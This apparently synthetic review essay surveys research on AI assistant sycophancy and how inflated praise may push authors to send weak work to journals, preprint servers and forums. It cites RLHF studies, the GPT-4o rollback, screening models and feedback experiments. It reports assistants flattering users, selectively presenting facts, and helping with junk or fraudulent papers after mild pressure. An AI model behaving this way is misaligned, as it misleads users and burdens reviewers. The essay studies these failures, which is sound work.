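# AI flattery and the burden on institutions that screen submissions

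## Flattery, submissions and the cost to third parties

A person can draft a research paper, a bug report or a legal filing with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and then ask the same assistant whether the result is any good. The assistant often rates the work more highly than it deserves. Flattery is an assistant's tendency to praise or agree with the user beyond what the evidence supports; researchers call it sycophancy.

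An undeserved compliment can also burden other people. An author who believes it may send the work to a screening institution, which is any body that must read submissions to decide which to accept, such as a journal, a preprint server (a public archive of papers that have not gone through peer review), a software project, a court, a patent office or a moderated forum. If the work is a low-merit submission, meaning one that the institution's own standards reject, regardless of who or what wrote it, reading it wastes someone's time. AI-assisted work is work of any quality that people write or develop with substantial help from an AI system, and plenty of it is good.

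### Why assistants flatter

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for flattery with three conditions, all of which a response must meet. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a view of their own abilities; the response moves toward that cue; and the move damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, which covers grounding in evidence, scrutiny of premises, and correction where it is due. Agreement alone is not enough, so approving a correct proof is not flattery. Praise without grounds meets the second condition, but a friendly tone by itself does not. An assistant can therefore respond warmly to a user's two years of work on a theory of gravity, provided it also tells them that the central equation fails.

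The usual explanation for flattery is training. Once a language model can predict text, companies train it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their picks as a numerical reward, and the company adjusts the assistant toward answers with high predicted rewards. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

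A modest bias can still grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user believes something false, and let *p* be the probability that the model agrees before this stage of training. Under light training, the change in that probability is approximately

$$\beta \; p(1-p)\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

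where β measures how hard the company trains toward the reward, and the two *r* terms are the average rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. Flattery grows whenever agreeing answers earn more on average. It barely moves when *p* is close to zero, because a model that almost never agrees with the false belief gives the training little to amplify.

The strength of people's preference for agreement is less certain than it seemed in 2023. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices, subtracting how often people preferred the less validating answer from how often they preferred the more validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had sampled, 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only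 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

Their breakdown by type of claim bears more directly on manuscripts and bug reports. Where users made valid claims about their own actions and outputs, the gaps were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points. Where nobody could verify such claims, the gaps were 8.6, 7.9 and minus 1.5. So people reward praise of their own work most when they have earned it, but in two of the three collections they also reward it when nobody can verify the claim. The same researchers found other sources of flattery. Automated judges that scored a small model for qualities such as supportiveness raised its inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with judges that played those qualities down. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised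 inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is the best-known case of user approval proving a poor guide. The company finished rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on 25 April and began removing it three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

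OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it. OpenAI later called that decision wrong. It had relied on user approval both to train the model and to check the result, and approval failed both times. Everything the user trial measured (ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use) also came from people talking to the model, so the trial could not have detected a cost to anyone else.

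### Costs outside the conversation

Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the activity that caused it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of a polluting factory, whose owner weighs the costs and profits of production but ignores the harm to the neighbours. The private cost is lower than the cost to society, so the factory produces too much. Sometimes the neighbours can pay the owner to produce less smoke, but only if a deal is easy to arrange and neither side knows much more than the other. Neither condition is likely to hold for an editor who receives papers from thousands of strangers.

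*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) applies the idea to flattery. In its model, a user talks to a chatbot that sometimes picks whichever reply will most strengthen the user's stated belief. The user then has an honest conversation with an unsuspecting second person. In simulations where the chatbot had flattered the user at every turn, ten rounds of that second conversation shifted the listener's beliefs by about 10%. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them mostly avoided delusion, but they still passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as users who did not know.

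That model describes false beliefs spreading from person to person, but the cost to a screening institution is different. An editor who sees that a paper is wrong and rejects it has not adopted the author's false belief, but has still spent an afternoon on the paper. The screening cost is the time and money an institution spends to judge one submission, and the institution incurs it even when it judges perfectly.

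AI flattery can burden institutions that screen submissions because authors decide how much to send and the institutions have to judge it. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, notes that generative AI lets authors produce more manuscripts more easily, while expert editors and referees remain scarce. Editors can't simply skip the bad papers because they have to evaluate papers to find out which ones are bad. Rough prose and careless presentation used to help them identify some of these early. Xie, one of the journal editors on the panel in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), said that conscientious authors now use AI to improve their presentation, which makes their papers harder to reject at first look and sends more of them on to associate editors. Employers face a similar problem. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites research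 by Galdin and Silbert, who found that generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to identify the stronger workers.

### Three causes of low-merit submissions

Bad submissions long predate AI, and flattery is only one way AI could add to them. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of journal review, assumes that an author submits when the expected value of reaching human review exceeds the cost of producing the paper. The decision therefore depends on the chance of reaching review, the value of reaching it, and the cost of production.

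Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author, the true chance of it is 2%, and the paper would take $50 worth of effort to write. The expected gain is $20, so the author does not write it. Any of three changes would lead the author to write and submit the paper. An assistant could cut the cost of writing to $10. A university payment could raise the value of acceptance to $5,000, which makes the expected gain $100. Or an assistant could praise the idea until the author believes the chance of acceptance is 10%, which makes the expected gain look like $100 when it is still $20. In each case the editor receives the same paper, and the author's calculation leaves out the editor's time.

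The first cause is that drafting now takes little effort, and the evidence for it is good. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a demonstration that produced three differently worded versions of a manuscript in about two hours each, all below the warning thresholds of similarity checkers, and a 42% rise in submissions to the journal *Organization Science* after ChatGPT's release. The second cause is that institutions reward volume. Universities hire and promote on publication counts, and some software companies pay bounties for reports of security flaws, so submitting can be worthwhile even for an author who knows the work is unlikely to be accepted. These incentives existed well before chatbots, and researchers had already documented them at length.

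Flattery is the third cause, and the evidence for it is less complete. Experiments support the claim that praise makes people more confident. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became more convinced that they were in the right. There is much less evidence that this confidence leads authors to submit more work, yet the case for asking AI companies to change how they train assistants depends on that link. If assistants were more candid, drafting would still be just as easy and promotion committees would still favor long publication lists. The change could reduce only the share of low-merit submissions that flattery causes, and the size of that share is unknown.

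### Mistaken and dishonest submitters

Flattery can explain a submission only if the author believed the praise, so it applies only to people who are honestly mistaken about their work. A fraudster who invents data knows the paper is unsound, and a spammer who sends fifty machine-written bug reports in the hope of one payment has no belief in their quality for praise to inflate.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a 2025 essay on the moderated forum LessWrong, addresses honest submitters, including people whose posts the forum had rejected. They have typically worked on a hard problem with a chatbot's encouragement and reached conclusions that feel profound. The essay warns them that the assistant's enthusiasm is "totally uncorrelated with the actual quality of your ideas", and that asking for brutal honesty does not help, because a critic that condemns everything is as uninformative as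 one that praises everything. This is one writer's judgement of the chatbots of mid-2025, not a measurement, but it does make clear that honest authors need feedback from an assistant that distinguishes good work from bad before they submit.

Submitters' motives range from innocent to malicious. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint server arXiv, tested 13 models on five classes of request, ordered by malice. According to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, the requests ranged from an amateur with ideas about gravity asking where regular people can post their theories, to someone asking for help submitting garbage papers under a rival's name. After a few simple follow-up messages, every model helped with at least some of the requests.

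Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist at the University of Surrey who studies low-quality papers, told *Nature*'s Elizabeth Gibney that guard rails are especially easy to get around when developers build models to seem agreeable. If he is right, agreeableness helps fraudsters as well as amateurs, but fraudsters benefit from the model's compliance with their requests rather than from flattery, which changes what the user believes. A company could reduce either compliance or flattery without affecting the other.

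Careless authors fall between the honest and the dishonest. They neither believe that their paper is good nor know that it is bad, because they have not checked. They are hard to classify even in principle, because praise might have led them not to check, or they might never have meant to.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Predictions from theory are conditional. For example, *Certification under Cheap Generation* implies that journal delays will grow if easier drafting brings in papers faster than AI tools add reviewing capacity. The model does not show whether papers are outpacing reviewing capacity in this way at any real journal.

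Experiments can show what flattery causes, because researchers randomly assign who receives it. But these experiments don't test submissions directly. The 2,405 participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues judged quarrels, some of them imaginary, and none had a manuscript to submit.

Institutional records can cover very large numbers of submissions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) draws on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, and finds that made-up references, a common error of AI systems, were disproportionately frequent among them. A made-up reference is good evidence that an author used AI and did not check the output. It is not evidence of what the author thought of the paper, because a deceived amateur and a paper mill can both produce one.

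The only evidence of why people submit is personal accounts, and those from both editors and authors have gaps. Albert, another editor on the *Generative AI in Publishing* panel, had seen more incoherent or unsuitable papers and had become quicker to reject them, but could not tell whether AI was responsible. Authors are better placed to know why they submitted, but only those who have since realized they were flattered can describe it, because an author who still believes the praise will report only that the paper was good.

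## What models of screening predict when drafts are cheap and authors are overconfident

An author who weighs the expected gain from acceptance against the cost of the work submits it when

$$\hat p \, B > c$$

where $\hat p$ is the chance of acceptance the author believes in, *B* is the benefit of acceptance, and *c* is the author's cost of producing and submitting the work. The true chance, *p*, matters only through its influence on that belief.

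Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance is worth $100 to an author, the paper costs $20 to write, and it has a 5% chance of being accepted. An author who knows this does not submit, because the expected return is only $5. The author would submit if praise raised their estimate of the chance to 25%, or if AI cut the cost of writing to $4. In either case, the author does not count the $30 that an editor might spend judging the paper.

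The consequences for the author differ, though. On average, a flattered author loses 15, while an author whose draft took little effort gains 1. A run of rejections ought to make the flattered author less confident, but it gives the other author no reason to stop.

Each fivefold change in this example, on its own, lowers the break-even point (the true chance above which submitting looks worthwhile) from 20% to 4%. Together they lower it to 0.8%, so an author submits a paper with a 2% chance only if they have both easier drafting and the praise. The rule also suggests that candour does less good as drafting gets easier. At a cost of 0.1, even an author with accurate beliefs would submit anything with a better than 0.1% chance, so correcting overconfident authors would keep out very few papers.

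### Volume and stated expectations

Easier drafting and flattery both bring in extra papers with poor prospects, so both raise volume and lower the acceptance rate. An editor who sees only those two numbers cannot tell which cause is at work. In the illustration, though, the author whose draft took little effort would put the chance of acceptance at 5%, and the flattered author would put it at 25%. Easier drafting should therefore lower the average chance that submitters state, while flattery should hold it up as the acceptance rate falls. To tell the two apart, an institution needs to track calibration, the match between how confident submitters are and how often they are right.

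Collecting such expectations is feasible. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Four days after the deadline, before anyone had seen a review, they began asking authors for each paper's chance of acceptance, mentioning that about 21% of submissions had been accepted over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Predictions of up to about 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level, higher predictions were unrelated to acceptance. In more than 5% of answers, the author predicted a 100% chance. Authors invited to review for the conference were better calibrated than other authors.

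ChatGPT came out a year later, so these authors were badly overconfident without its help. A large gap between authors' stated chances of acceptance and the actual rate is therefore not evidence of flattery by itself. Better evidence would be a gap that widened as people began asking AI for feedback, especially if it widened most among those who asked. Lawford also cites the NeurIPS gap. Lawford's model compares submission quotas with fees and lets calibration differ from author to author.

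The survey also has a selection problem. Authors who overrate a paper are more likely to submit it, so submitters as a group can look overconfident even if authors in general are not. And the survey could not include the people who matter most for this question, those who decided against submitting but might have submitted after a little praise.

### How agreement misleads even a careful reasoner

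An author can end up with an inflated belief without being vain or careless. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who revises beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. That user can still become almost certain of something false.

The user starts 50% confident in each of two answers to a factual question. In each round, the user voices one answer, chosen at random in proportion to their current confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flattering one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, updates their belief,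 and begins the next round. The researchers varied how often the chatbot flattered, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted the users who at any point reached 99% confidence in the wrong answer.

Users almost never became 99% confident in the wrong answer when the chatbot was impartial. This happened significantly more often when the chatbot flattered in only 10% of rounds, and in half of all conversations when it flattered every time. A little flattery is enough because each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a user reaches 99% after hearing twelve more reports for the wrong answer than against it. A user who drifts toward the error also voices it more often, and then hears more in its favour.

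Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the chatbot can choose between two true facts, at least one supports a wrong opinion 64% of the time, even though only 40% of the facts do. An assistant can mislead an author in the same way by listing a manuscript's real strengths and leaving out its fatal flaw.

Warning users helped more. Those who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, and who estimated how often it did, went wrong much less often. But when the flattery rate was between 10% and 50%, they still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Heavier flattery was easier for them to detect. Selected true facts misled these users more often than invented ones did, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to selection being harder to detect.

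These results depend on the user having no other source of evidence. A frank colleague or a rejection letter would interrupt the feedback. The results also depend on the chatbot flattering users by agreeing with whatever they have just said. An author who realistically gives a paper a 5% chance would mostly voice doubts, and this chatbot would mostly confirm them. A chatbot that praised the paper whatever the author said would do more damage. At the strength of evidence used in the simulation, if favourable remarks outnumbered unfavourable ones by four, the author's belief would rise from 5% to 21%, just above the 20% threshold for submitting in the earlier illustration.

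### When effort no longer separates strong work from weak

The submission rule leaves out the institution's response. *The Verification Bottleneck* includes it by modeling an editor who uses reviewers' time optimally, and finds that easy drafting can still do harm.

Researchers in this model know how good their own work is, and the editor does not. The editor can see a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is, and commits in advance to how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when an hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge. A weak researcher refrains from imitating strong ones only as long as

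$$v_{\text{strong}} - v_{\text{weak}} \;\le\; c_{\text{strong}} - c_{\text{weak}}$$

Here *v* is the value to the weak researcher of the review given to each kind of paper, and *c* is the effort of drafting that paper. Better drafting tools shrink the right-hand side toward zero. The editor can respond by demanding more scope from strong researchers, but then reviewers have to read the additional material. To preserve any fixed difference on the left, the editor eventually needs more reviewer time than any finite budget provides.

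So the editor has to narrow the difference in scrutiny between strong and weak papers. Strong papers get less than they merit, because deeper review would attract imitators, and weak papers get more, to keep their authors from imitating. An average hour of reviewing then yields less verified knowledge, and volunteers respond by offering fewer hours. Beyond some level of technology, neither reviewer time nor verified knowledge increases, and both may fall. The reduction in reviewer hours adds to the original loss. If the burden on reviewers rises with the square of their hours, and 10% more time would yield about 5% more verified knowledge, the total loss is about a third larger than it would be with reviewer time fixed.

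The number of researchers stays the same throughout, so these results do not depend on a rise in submissions. They arise because quality is private. If the editor could observe it, the same advances in drafting would not reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time. The other important assumption is that AI does not reduce the cost of an hour of human reviewing. Even under these assumptions, the decline can level off once the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart, and society may still benefit overall because research costs less to produce.

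In this model, every researcher knows how good their work is, so nobody is flattered. If flattery led a weak researcher to believe the work was strong, that researcher would overestimate what deep review would bring, which would raise the perceived left-hand side of the inequality. Flattery would then weaken the same deterrent as easier drafting, but by acting on the opposite side of the inequality.

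### When better screening does not shorten the queue

*Certification under Cheap Generation* deals with volume. Its journal receives genuine papers, flawed papers and marginal ones, which are technically valid but insignificant. An AI validity check catches some of the flawed papers and, by construction, none of the marginal ones. Everything that gets through joins a queue for human review, where the average wait is

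$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - M}$$

with μ the number of papers that reviewers can process in a period and *M* the number that reach them. The wait grows steeply near capacity. If reviewers can process 100 papers a month, the wait is 0.1 months when 90 arrive, 0.2 when 95 arrive and 0.5 when 98 arrive.

Suppose the 90 papers consist of 40 genuine, 25 flawed and 25 marginal ones. A new AI check removes 15 of the flawed papers, and the wait drops to 0.04 months. If easier drafting meanwhile brings in 20 more marginal papers, 95 reach the reviewers and the wait is twice as long as before the journal had the check. In general, the wait falls only if the time AI saves and the papers it removes together outweigh the additional papers that reach people.

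Screening can also attract submissions. When a journal filters out flawed papers, acceptance becomes more credible and so more valuable to genuine authors. If AI only freed up reviewers' time, the faster service would attract more submissions, but the wait would still be shorter than before. If AI also makes acceptance more valuable, it can attract so many more submissions that the wait does not fall.

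Which tool relieves reviewers depends on what is in the queue. The alternative to a validity check is significance triage, in which AI removes marginal papers before people see them. Per percentage point of detection, triage reduces the load on reviewers relative to validity checking by the ratio

$$\frac{N_m}{N_f}\cdot\frac{1+\eta_m}{1+\eta_f}$$

where the *N* terms count marginal and flawed submissions and the η terms measure how strongly each kind of submitter responds to the risk of being caught. With twice as many marginal papers as flawed ones and equal responses, triage is worth twice as much. The formula assumes that triage never discards genuine work. If it does discard some, the wait still falls, but the journal loses good papers.

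For flattered submitters, η is probably close to zero. A mass producer who knows that their papers are trivial sends fewer of them when triage improves. But an author whom an assistant has persuaded that a trivial paper is important expects it to pass, so better triage does not deter them, and the journal has to catch each paper individually.

Another main result is that, compared with a platform that only checks validity, a journal encourages more substantive work only if its reviewers do not reward presentation too much relative to substance. The weight reviewers can give presentation without losing this advantage shrinks as polishing takes less effort, so a review process can become harmful even if reviewers behave as before. Reviewers do seem to give presentation some weight. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025, a one-point higher presentation score was associated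 with an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, holding the reviewer's other scores constant. Some of that is presumably a fair reward for clarity.

Acceptance also loses value when reviewers let in bad papers. Capable authors then stop submitting, which raises the share of bad papers and lowers the value of acceptance further. In a numerical example, 97% of genuine authors submit when there is one junk paper for every ten of them, and 73% do when there are four. With nearly seven, about 29% still submit, but with slightly more junk none do. Removing the junk afterwards does not by itself bring the authors back. The example pessimistically assumes that reviewers accept marginal papers as often as genuine ones, and the trap disappears if reviewers accept no junk.

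### Whether checking can become cheap as well

Both models assume that drafting gets easier while human judgement does not. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, explains why this is so damaging. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise, data and months of work, so the effort acted as a rough filter. Peer review, citation and journal prestige all developed while that filter was in place. In the earlier illustration, a writing cost of 20 kept out every paper whose author accurately put its chance below 20%, without taking any of the editor's time. AI has weakened the filter, and on Ma's account reviewers and editors can do their jobs properly and still fall behind.

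Ma gives two reasons why better AI alone will not fix this. First, paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems even as the best ones improve, because institutions reward work that looks plausible. Second, improvements help generation more than verification. One person with a better generator can produce many more papers, but a verifier still has to work through each paper separately, and a complex claim is hard to split into pieces that can be checked in parallel.

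The point about bad actors is convincing, but the scaling argument is weaker. Checking every paper separately is a burden only if each check is expensive, and a computer that could check a paper for a few cents would keep up with almost any number of submissions. Ma's evidence that automated checking is poor comes partly from tests from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

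Ma and *Certification under Cheap Generation* also disagree about which part of checking is the bottleneck. Ma thinks it is validity, because prose hides how claims depend on evidence and every reader has to reconstruct the argument. His proposed "blueprints" are meant to make this easier. *Certification under Cheap Generation* argues that AI can scale the checking of validity, while judging significance takes up human attention. An experiment described in that paper gives some support to each view. Autonomous AI agents produced 936 studies that scored above recent human preprints on rigour and below them on novelty and significance, which is the profile of a marginal paper. But when referees judged drafts from the text alone, they flagged 11 of 16 flawed versions and 10 of 16 corrected ones, so they could barely tell valid work from invalid.

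There is a case for optimism because institutions can make checking faster too. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, tools that cut the reviewer time needed for a given depth of scrutiny never reduce verified knowledge and can raise it. Better information about quality before review can also raise it. The obvious candidates for such tools are automated checks of code, calculations and formal proofs. Authors could run the same checks before submitting, and accurate results would correct the inflated beliefs they use to decide whether to submit.

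People can also check submissions faster if they have less to do at the start. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models a process in which peers first sort short summaries, at ten an hour, and full reviews come later. Twenty people sort each paper, which takes about two hours in total. Even if these quick judgements are twice as noisy as a full review, the process accepts 90.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, and at three times the noise it accepts 85.8%. If quick and full judgements both get noisier, selection remains better than it is now until noise reaches about six times today's level. Present selection is a low standard, since a single full review in the model correlates only about 0.54 with a paper's quality. Nobody has measured how noisy the quick sorting would be in practice.

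However, making reports easier to write does not make papers easier to check. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan 2026) models reviewers who can also use AI. Accepting an invitation takes a reviewer some time, and submitting a convincing report earns some credit. While AI reports are unconvincing, only conscientious people accept, and all of them read the paper. Once an AI report earns enough credit to make up for the time, everyone accepts and many don't read the paper. If accepting takes time worth 3 units of credit and a fully convincing report earns 5, this happens when an AI report earns 60% of the full credit. The share of reviewers doing real work then drops all at once, and the editor receives more reports containing less information. This result depends on treating AI-written reports as pure noise. If they were accurate, even a report forwarded unread would tell the editor something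 useful about the paper.

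## Experiments on what assistants say about weak work and how users respond

Flattery adds to an editor's workload only if an assistant overrates weak work, this raises the author's confidence, and the author then submits something they would otherwise have kept back. There is good evidence that assistants overrate some kinds of work and respond more warmly to an author than to a stranger. The evidence on confidence is mixed, and candid feedback seems to lower confidence more than flattery raises it. There is almost no evidence on the decision to submit.

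### How AI models rate strangers' papers

In most tests of AI judgement, the model reviews a paper by a stranger who takes no part in the conversation, so an overly generous review is not flattery. These tests show how well the model judges a paper when it has no user to please.

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed tests, and its latest version uses models from 2026. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro each reviewed 100 papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, in a simulation with three reviewers, author replies and a summing-up by a senior reviewer. Their average scores on a ten-point scale were 5.44, 5.69 and 5.65, respectively. The conference's human reviewers had given the same papers an average of about 5.41, so GPT-5.5 was hardly more generous than they were, and the other two were more generous by about a quarter of a point.

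The reviewing models favored papers by other AIs. For each human paper, an AI agent wrote one on the same topic. The models scored the AI papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher and accepted 56% to 71% of them, compared with 47% to 49% of the human papers. Yet the agent had not run any experiments. It had predicted its results to keep costs down, and Li and colleagues had capped its claimed improvements at the size of those in the matching human paper. A journal that knew this would reject the work, but the papers looked ordinary, so a human referee might have missed the problem too.

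To find out whether people shared the models' preference, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the models had most favoured the AI paper. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science judged which paper in each pair was stronger, without knowing who had written it. With two judgements per pair, they chose the human paper 17 times (57%) and the AI paper 10 times (33%). That lead is small enough to be luck, but the annotators clearly did not share the models' strong preference.

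Changes in style alone also raised the scores. When an AI reworded 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the acceptance threshold of 6. An author who polishes a draft with an assistant before asking for a verdict may therefore get a more favorable one for the same research.

Some models are much more lenient reviewers than others. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by GPT, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. The effect looks smaller in real reviewing, where a person usually stays involved. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews, at least 15.8% of which were AI-assisted.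 The AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper about 0.14 points higher than human reviews did and raised its probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

A model can also overrate weak work without being lenient on average. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which fully AI-written reviews bunched their ratings so tightly that they failed to separate good papers from bad. If human reviewers would give a weak paper 3 and a strong one 8, and a model gives them 5 and 6, the model's average matches the reviewers' average, but the weak paper's author sees a score two points too high. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) makes the related point that a predicted score of 3.05 is almost useless until someone converts it into a rank among other papers. An author who asks a model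 about a single manuscript doesn't get that rank.

The models in *LLM-REVAL* did better. On 100 papers that human reviewers had clearly liked or disliked, GPT-5.5 predicted the conference's decision correctly for 80, Gemini for 78 and DeepSeek for 66. The models could also be harsh, scoring papers that exposed the failures or risks of AI systems 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers proposing new methods that had received the same human scores. So recent models can judge a paper's quality fairly well, at least when the user is not the author.

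### The same draft as the user's own or a stranger's

Information about the author can change a model's verdict even when the text stays the same. In an audit of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, Howell and colleagues gave it the same papers with and without an author's name and university. With those details visible, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often, a drop of about a quarter.

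A test of flattery has to vary whether the user is the author. Naveed and Fain varied this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), using GPT-5.4-mini and a published set of arguments, mathematical work and poems. The model gave feedback on each piece with no comment from the user, and again after the user said they had written it, said they had not, or gave an opinion of it. GPT-4o then judged which feedback was more positive. If the user's remark made no difference, GPT-4o would pick each version about half the time. Naveed and Fain also repeated the test with the model instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

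| User's remark | Feedback more positive with the remark: ordinary model | With accuracy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Really likes the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| Wrote the work | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| Did not write the work | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| Really dislikes the work | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The assistant usually gave warmer feedback when users said they had written the work, but saying they had not written it made little difference. The accuracy instructions roughly halved the effect of claiming authorship. The user's own opinion of the draft mattered even more. Users who said they disliked their draft almost always got a more negative response, so this assistant would discourage a doubtful author as readily as it encouraged a hopeful one, whatever the draft's merits.

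These percentages show how often the feedback was warmer, but not by how much. One extra encouraging sentence could be enough, and a friendly tone is not flattery by itself. Measures of flattery have trouble telling the two apart. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to show more signs of listening, and standard measures then flagged almost every reply as validating or more positive. Some of the 79.5% may therefore be courtesy. Another benchmark, Syco-Bench, comes closer to measuring flattery of substance, because according to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) it includes a test of how much a model favours the user's idea over someone else's.

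In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) separated tone from substance. They gave a model summaries of "a study I ran" and asked what the results showed. The summaries covered a genuine effect, a spurious one, a solid finding of no effect, and a study too small to settle the question. The requests ranged from neutral to openly slanted, and an AI judge compared each of the 480 responses with the correct interpretation. Five responses presented the results as better than they were. When the request was neutral, the model reached a wrong conclusion in 1 of 120 cases.

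Slanted requests changed the tone much more often than the conclusions, but there were exceptions. The model dismissed the genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses when asked to be brutally critical, which supports the LessWrong essay's warning that demanding brutal honesty does not produce a useful critic. A request for a completely honest and objective assessment led to only 4 wrong conclusions out of 120. When asked for the strongest positive case, the model misread the small study every time, though mostly by stating too firmly that there was no effect.

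This is evidence against the idea that assistants routinely misreport a user's results to please them. But the test was easy because the summaries already contained the statistics needed to reach the right answer. The flaw in a bad manuscript is usually harder to find.

Assistants defer to users even on plain facts. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,600 questions with short, checkable answers, sometimes adding a correct or incorrect opinion from the user. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was incorrect.

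They also compared 21 ways of wording the opinion. The most damaging was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points to 28%. Some of that drop may come from literal reading, since the user has just told the model what "we" think. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Whether users claimed expertise of their own changed accuracy by at most 2 points. If that holds for longer work, an amateur and a professor with the same mistaken theory would get about the same amount of agreement.

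### What agreement does to confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026) open *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* by describing how they asked Gemini 3 Pro about their idea for a paper on flattering AI. It called the topic "strong, timely, and high-impact". That may be true, but they wanted to know how such agreement affects people who are wrong.

Their theory starts with a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. In fact, the chatbot produces examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has just stated. Let $d_0$ be the user's original evidence, $d_1$ the chatbot's example, and *p* the user's belief in a hypothesis *h*. Averaging over the hypotheses the user might state, and the examples each would bring, gives

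$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The left side is the average belief after seeing the example, and the right side is the belief before seeing it. The two are equal because the examples reflect only what the user already thought, so a large group of such users gets no closer to the truth. But a single user who keeps stating the same hypothesis keeps seeing examples that fit it and becomes increasingly certain. The mechanism resembles the one in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, but Batista and Griffiths also tested it on people.

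The experiment adapted a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". The sequence 8-10-12 fits that guess, so it doesn't help them find the real rule, while 2-8-14 obeys the real rule and shows that the guess is wrong.

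The 557 participants each played with one of five versions of GPT-5.1-Chat. Four of them produced these results:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

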